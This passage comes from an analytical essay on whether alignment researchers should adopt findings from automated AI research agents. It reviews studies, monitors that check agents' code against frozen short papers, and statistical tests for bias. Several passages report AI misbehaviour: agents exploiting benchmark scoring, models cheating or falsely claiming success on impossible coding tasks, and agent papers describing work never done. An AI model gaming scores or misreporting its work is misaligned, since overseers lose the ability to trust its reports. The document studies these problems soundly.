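In the formula, c is much larger for a conclusion than for a script. If a researcher needs three weeks to check an agent's finding and four to produce a comparable one herself, using the agent saves time only if more than three-quarters of its findings hold up. She could reasonably turn down findings from an agent whose code she accepts every day. Held-out tests prepared in advance, and code that others can rerun, would lower c.

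Passing software tests can also give false reassurance about research. A test may confirm that the code for an experiment on deception runs and computes an average correctly, but not that the average measures deception. A team used to approving agents' code quickly could do the same with results that need a slower reading.

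## What AI agents have found in alignment research and what was done with it

Some alignment findings are almost as easy to check as code. If a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures the behavior that an AI agent's proposed training method should improve, researchers can run the method and look at the score. Anthropic chose problems of this kind for two 2026 studies of its automated alignment researchers. In both, the agents' best methods scored higher than the human methods in the comparison. There is little public evidence that anyone has used those methods since, and it is too early to tell whether resistance is a reason.

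### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A strong model that copies the weak model also copies its mistakes, so the aim is to find a training method that lets the strong model do better than the weak one.

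The study measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these results correspond to getting 64.6% and 79.4% of questions right, respectively.

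The comparison favored the agents because they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned old ones, and because they could adapt to the test by submitting answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

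The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. If the researchers had chosen which ideas to test, they might have rejected some good ones even without any bias against AI. An agent's work cost only about $22 an hour, so the researchers could test ideas instead of guessing which would work. They do not report how often their expectations were right, so it is unclear how many good ideas they would have rejected.

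The researchers also found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than proposing such methods themselves would have. They give no figures, and because they had designed the task, they were unusually well placed to check the answers. Still, checking this kind of finding seems quick enough that an agent would be worth using even if many of its ideas failed.

### One method in production

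The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method compares the weak labels with the strong model's initial predictions, estimates which labels are wrong, and retrains the model on corrected labels. It raised the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic describes the method tested in the trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, less than their best method. The method works only if the strong model already has fairly clear preferences, and on the production data they were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out because they only had the model make a quick choice between A and B. Even the people who had run the agents could not be sure whether the method or their adaptation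 of it was at fault, much like the laboratories whose copied lasers did not work.

One unsuccessful trial of one method supports a narrower conclusion than the headline on the technology news site The Decoder, which stressed that the results had vanished in production. The trial also shows that a record of adoption alone can mislead. A list of agents' methods that Anthropic had not adopted would include this one and might suggest resistance, although the researchers had tried it and had a good reason to stop.

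### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, using a small open model. Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

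On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these results across three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another counts as 40%, not the 50% an ordinary average would give, and failing to improve on just one benchmark brings the overall score to zero. Methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities also scored zero.

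The best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behavior in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model probes another in invented conversations.

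### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team then implemented and scored. The table combines figures from the version of the study that Anthropic published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

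| Problem | Human ideas | Agents' best score | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0.0 |

The agents took 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost roughly $130, plus processors. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $1,200.

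Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because an agent whose first attempt scored zero could find out why and try again, whereas the human researchers could not see how their ideas scored and improve them. This put the researchers at a severe disadvantage, since an otherwise good method could score zero if it failed to help on one benchmark. All nine human ideas on social bias and reward hacking scored zero.

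The agents' figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. An error that large could explain much of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where the best human idea scored 12%, but not their lead on jailbreaks, where the best human idea scored 10%.

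Anthropic illustrates the August results by comparing the agents' best work with the researchers' average work, which is more flattering to the agents than comparing the best of each. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### Starting from a human idea

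The study also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on such problems.

Human ideas could still be useful to the agents. Every run began with a review of published research, and the agents could abandon the researcher's idea once they had given it a fair try. An appendix to Chen and colleagues' blog version shows that the best human idea and the best agent method on deception shared a core mechanism. Both trained the model to stand by its own honest answers when someone pressures it. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

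Many of these findings therefore come from outside but contain familiar ideas. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer AI-generated ideas that resemble their own. If safety researchers share this preference, they should accept these findings more easily than strange ones. A few of the methods in the April study were less familiar, and Wen and colleagues call one of them "alien".

People may matter more in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of benchmarks and found that humans were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. An agent designing a benchmark lacks the score that an existing benchmark would provide to show within an hour whether an idea works.

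### A more cautious title

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, but its main results did not change. They dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the abstract, they now call the human methods "one-shot" and say that the agents' methods "largely" preserved general ability. In the August version, they had contrasted an "objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". In the later one, they say that benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works, which leaves room for the benchmarks to be wrong.

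According to the appendix, models trained with these methods became worse at following detailed instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted the methods because each drop was within the margin of error, but their test could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points, and drops on all ten problems are unlikely to be chance. A product team that rejected one of these methods for fear of making its model less useful would have evidence to support that concern.

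### Training a stronger model

In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

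The result suggests that agents could save a laboratory a lot of work, but the agent chose its winner using the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure. The audit also covered only the ten problems, while production training has many other goals. Chen and colleagues do not report that Anthropic used the data in a released model.

### Short papers frozen before the results

The agents' work covered 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to understand by rerunning them all, so each agent had to write a short paper before training a model. The paper explained the idea, cited at least five earlier works, and described the training objective, the data and the settings. The system froze the text before any result came in, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards.

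An AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behavior. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the work. An agent that edited its code needed new approval. The held-out data was stored in a separate account that the agents could not open.

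These checks address a problem Lee and colleagues found in other agents' papers, which often described work the agents had not done. The checks are not foolproof, partly because the first monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and may have shared their blind spots. The study also did not test whether people could understand the papers or use the methods without help. Even a complete list of settings can leave out tacit knowledge.

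### Findings without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the April study as an example of a task that a program can score. To see how agents would do without such a score, they gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 worth of AI use. The papers' own authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, but they based their conclusions on small or artificial datasets and stuck with approaches that were not working.

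These reviewers could easily have shown not-invented-here bias, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, the agent's own AI reviews never recommended acceptance either, and they raised many of the same objections. So the rejections were probably justified, although two papers are too few to say much about agents in general.

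*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, describes three categories that are useful for sorting such findings. Empirical research means designing and running experiments. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, in which Cotton-Barratt includes benchmark design. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned. Anthropic's two studies mainly automated empirical research, while the trial on Opus 4.8 was closer to direct work. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress.

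Resistance could also differ between direct work, empirical findings and conceptual findings, though nobody has tested this. Direct work produces a better-behaved model, which a laboratory can use without anyone changing how they think. An empirical finding comes with a score that a skeptic can check. People have to judge a conceptual finding by its argument, which leaves the most room for both bias against its source and undetected errors. Such errors are the main concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

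### Uptake and reactions so far

As of early December 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published a replication of the agents' methods, reported using any of them in a released model, or explained why it rejected any of them. The clearest follow-up is Anthropic's August study, which kept the parallel agents and shared forum from April and followed the earlier advice to develop methods on several datasets and test them on new ones. Anthropic has visibly reused its way of running agents, but not the training methods they found. The teams released their code, so anyone can try both.

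This is weak evidence of resistance. One study is only about eight months old and the other about three, laboratories do not publish everything they try, and many human methods also go unused. A fairer test would take agents' methods and human methods that came out at about the same time with similar scores, and compare how many from each group other teams tried.

Researchers' public comments mostly concern AI systems in general. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and coauthored the April study, hopes for a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute warns that models are better at sounding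 right than at being right. Greenblatt's and Herd's objections concern how AI models behave, and would apply equally to a model built by their own colleagues. The researchers Transformer spoke to knew of no standard test for whether a model is trustworthy enough to do alignment research.

No published survey appears to have measured whether safety researchers discount findings because they come from AI agents. The short papers from the August study would suit an experiment on this, because their methods already have scores. Experimenters could randomly label each paper as an AI agent's or a colleague's and ask researchers to predict how well its method did. Comparing the predictions with the real scores would show whether researchers were too harsh on the papers labelled as an agent's or too generous to the others.

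## Telling justified doubt from bias toward AI safety findings

If a safety laboratory adopts fewer of its AI agents' findings than of its researchers' own, bias is only one possible reason. The agents may be wrong more often, or their mistakes may be harder to catch. Anyone testing for bias must first work out how much doubt the evidence supports.

### Why an agent's mistakes may be harder to catch

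In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that even AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. They also argue that reviewers would miss more of the errors than they do in human work.

Agents' mistakes can be hard to catch, partly because developers train agents on people's approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own) might name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

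Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, all ten will mislead once in ten billion times. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they will all mislead one time in ten. The volume of agents' work makes shared assumptions harder to trace and pressures reviewers to hurry. Finally, research on very capable AI may come to depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

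This is a reason for extra checking, but it does not establish how much a team should discount an agent's findings. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many errors survive review in AI and human research, and they concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates do not measure how often the models' research is wrong.

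### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Considering the source of a finding is not in itself a bias. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the physics, or look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

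Most people judge both the work itself and the person who produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably could not invent such a good story. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs, so she also relies on having no reason to suspect him.

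Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do sound work. They have less evidence of this for an AI agent, so they may reasonably hold its report to a higher standard than an identical one by a colleague. Knowing how an agent worked can also justify more trust in its report. For example, in Anthropic's second study, the agents could not rewrite their explanations after seeing the results.

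Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more optimistic about judging an automated researcher's output. He argues that a human-level automated researcher would work in his team's own field, so the team could read and understand its work. Researchers can already score progress in several areas, and could have models repeat the most interesting results many times. Repetition catches chance results, but not a mistake that every copy of the model makes. Leike also admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

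Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different findings in mind. Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that improves a clear metric, fairly hopeful about experiments, and most worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about the overall assessment of whether a new model is safe, which combines many studies and requires judgment about how they overlap. A team could therefore have good reason to accept an agent's claim that a method raises a benchmark score but doubt its conclusion that the model is now safe. A researcher who discounts both claims equally may be doing so because they came from an AI.

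### An unbiased team that adopts no AI findings

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how far justified doubt can go. Suppose 60% of agents' findings and 80% of researchers' findings are right. The team runs the same check on all of them, and it passes 90% of the right findings and 20% of the wrong ones:

| Per 100 findings | AI agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and pass the check | 54 | 72 |
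| Wrong, but pass the check | 8 | 4 |
| Share of passing findings that are right | 87% | 95% |

Suppose that adopting a wrong finding does nine times as much harm as missing a right one. The team should then adopt a finding only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, because at 90% adopting it and missing it do equal expected harm. It adopts the 76 human findings that passed and none of the 62 AI findings that did. This means missing 54 right AI findings, but adopting all 62 would do as much harm as missing 72, because eight of them are wrong (8 × 9).

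The team could use more of the agents' findings if it checked them a second time. If the second check has the same pass rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 97% of the AI findings that pass both checks will be correct. A team that still rejected these findings while accepting human findings that are correct 95% of the time would be applying a double standard.

The concerns that Bowkis and colleagues raise would change these numbers. If agents' mistakes are the kind reviewers miss, the first check might pass half of the wrong AI findings instead of a fifth, and only 73% of the findings that passed would be right. Shared blind spots would weaken the second check. If, in the original example, it approved every wrong finding that passed the first, 86% of the findings that passed both would be right. This is slightly lower than after the first check alone, because the second check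 would reject only right findings.

The confidence a team needs before acting on a finding also depends on what the finding is for. If a wrong finding does only three times as much harm as a missed one, as might be true of a faster way to search logs, the required confidence falls to 75% and the team should adopt AI findings after one check. For a warning that a safeguard is failing, missing a real problem may do more harm than investigating a false alarm. If it does four times as much, any warning that is more than 20% likely to be right deserves investigation, which in this example includes the agents' unchecked warnings. General distrust of AI is therefore hardest to justify when an agent warns of a problem.

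### What acceptance and success rates can show

In the example, an unbiased team accepts 76% of human findings and no AI findings, so unequal acceptance rates do not prove bias. Researchers who study discrimination in lending have the same difficulty, because a bank may know things about applicants that are missing from the researchers' data.

Researchers testing for discrimination often compare success rates. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. Likewise, if the AI findings a team adopts hold up more often than the human ones, the team may be holding AI findings to a higher standard.

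This comparison can also mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. One group's borrowers repay 71% of the time and the other's 64%, only because more of the first group's applicants are well above that threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice. In a laboratory, the adopted AI findings might be mostly near-certain benchmark results, while the adopted human findings include more arguments that barely meet the standard for adoption.

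Gaebler and Goel prove that comparing both acceptance rates and success rates is more reliable than comparing either alone. A group with a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate faces a higher bar, provided that good and bad cases are about equally easy to tell apart in each group. They found this condition held approximately in data on lending, education and criminal justice.

The combined test could easily fail in a safety laboratory. Suppose the team in the example checks AI findings twice and human findings once. It now adopts 50% of the AI findings, of which 97% are right, and 76% of the human findings, of which 95% are right. The test would indicate bias against AI, even though the team holds both sources to the same 90% threshold. The difference arises because the extra check makes it easier to tell right AI findings from wrong ones. For a fair test, the laboratory would have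 to apply the same checks to a sample of findings from each source.

Comparing borderline acceptances measures reviewers' standards more directly. A laboratory could assign findings to reviewers at random and look at those that lenient reviewers adopt but strict ones would not. If the AI findings in this group hold up much more often than the human ones, reviewers are probably holding AI findings to a higher standard. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 97% and 90% in how often findings hold up, the laboratory would need about 190 borderline findings of each kind, probably more than most safety teams adopt in years.

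All these comparisons use only adopted findings, because nobody usually learns whether a rejected finding was correct. A laboratory could retest a random sample of rejected findings, but rejecting many correct ones does not prove bias either. In the example with one check, 60% of the rejected AI findings are correct, compared with a third of the rejected human findings.

Retesting only the AI findings that passed the check but were still rejected by the team would be more informative. If about 87% are right, the team's doubt was justified. If 95% are right, the team has been too skeptical and should start adopting such findings, whether its mistake came from bias or from an outdated estimate. This works only if the retest can reliably show whether a finding is right, which a held-out test can do for a training method but not for most conceptual arguments.

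### Hiding the source or changing the label

Source blinding hides information that reviewers could properly use. If half the findings in the example come from agents and reviewers do not know which, a finding that passes the check is 91% likely to be right. Reviewers would adopt every finding that passes, including those from AI, which are only 87% likely to be right. By the team's own estimate of the consequences, this is worse than adopting only the human findings.

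If reviewers rate a finding again after learning its source, an unbiased reviewer would lower her rating from 91% to 87% for an AI finding and raise it to 95% for a human one. A reviewer who drops to 60% on learning that an agent did the work is giving the source too much weight, unless she can point to something specific about that agent. The laboratory needs an up-to-date error record to know how large a change is reasonable.

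Blinding is also hard to do thoroughly. Code and logs may reveal that an agent did the work, but withholding them deprives reviewers of some of their best evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also note that models can recognize authorship from clues too subtle for people to check, so AI reviewers may be hard to blind.

Swapping the labels on reports, as in the labelling experiments, isolates the label's effect, but part of that effect may be justified. In the example, reviewers should rate a finding eight points lower if they believe an agent produced it. Experimenters could remove this justification by using reports whose accuracy they know, assigning labels so that half the reports under each label are sound, and telling reviewers they have done so. If reviewers still rated reports with the AI label lower, and this did not help them catch more flaws, the difference would probably be bias.

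Staff would have to agree beforehand to an experiment with false labels, and the laboratory would have to keep the mislabelled reports out of real decisions. Reviewers who know their answers won't be acted on may be more generous, or more careless, than in their normal reviews.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Several causes could be present at once, but they call for different remedies:

| Cause of low uptake | Evidence for it | Remedy |
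|---|---|---|
| Agents are often wrong | A random sample of their findings fails retests | Improve the agents, or limit their findings to uses where mistakes are cheap |
| Checks miss agents' mistakes | Deliberately planted errors get through | Add a check that uses different data, methods or models |
| The team's opinion is out of date | Findings hold up more often than the team predicts | Show the team the current error record |
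| The label lowers ratings too far | Ratings fall by more than the error record supports | Collect a blind rating first |
| Researchers are protecting their own work | They reject findings that would replace their methods but accept similar ones that would not | Give credit for using others' findings, or try perspective taking |

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using planted errors to get the evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another would try to find them with an agent's help. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, so a good result would be only partly reassuring.

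The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If the checks miss half of the wrong findings, encouraging researchers to be more open to agents' work will lead them to adopt more of them. Another check will not persuade a researcher who objects to having her method replaced, and she may cite a single ambiguous result from it as a reason to wait.

### Mathematicians and proofs by AI

Mathematicians can sometimes accept a proof without having to trust its source. For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Cornelißen (2026) points out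 in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood the proof.

The certification used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The hypothesis had to be stated correctly, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

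People with no connection to the proof could run the checks themselves. On the day of the release, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that two independently written checking programs accepted the full proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the company behind the proof. This connection matters less than it would for a written review, because the checking programs produced the result and others could reproduce it.

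According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people using AI found a number of bugs in Lean's core checker and similar programs in 2026, and some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless told to, but he took the bugs seriously enough to write a new checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Mathematicians thus responded to a justified doubt by improving the check, which they can now use on human proofs too.

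OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, also came fully written in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Acceptance was less straightforward for the 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems that OpenAI posted on October 6. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026), and it withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

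A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. It broke an argument in one manuscript, and two others relied on the same construction, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). This is a small example of the correlated errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that is not the collection's error rate, because one day is too short to find every error.

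Some of the opposition had nothing to do with errors. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians said nobody in the field had asked for this work, and called the mass release a display of power. The group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to mathematics centered on human understanding. Fields Medalist Terence Tao shared its statement. A correct proof that nobody understands may be worth less to someone who values understanding, so this objection need not be bias. It would be bias if the group used it as a reason to doubt that a checked proof was correct.

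### Why most safety claims have no such check

A safety claim is usually about how a trained model will behave, often in situations it has not encountered. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real model. Experts also have no agreed formal statement of "this model does not deceive people" that they could examine in advance, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis.

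Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes harm. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's answers to a set of questions about honesty. In physics, later experiments have often exposed what earlier judgment missed, but an error in a safety assessment might be discovered only after the harm has occurred.

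Some parts of a safety finding are easier to check than others, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes publishing a "blueprint" with each paper to make the remaining parts easier to judge. It would list the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and show how they connect. Ma took the idea from how mathematicians divide a long proof into small pieces for the proof assistant Lean, and has built a prototype for research in general.

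Ma does not expect blueprints to be as certain as proofs, and preparing a blueprint takes expert work. Blueprints could also help a safety team see what a disagreement is about. A reviewer who doubts an agent's conclusion would have to name the claim or assumption she rejects, and the team could then check whether she had accepted the same assumption in a colleague's paper.
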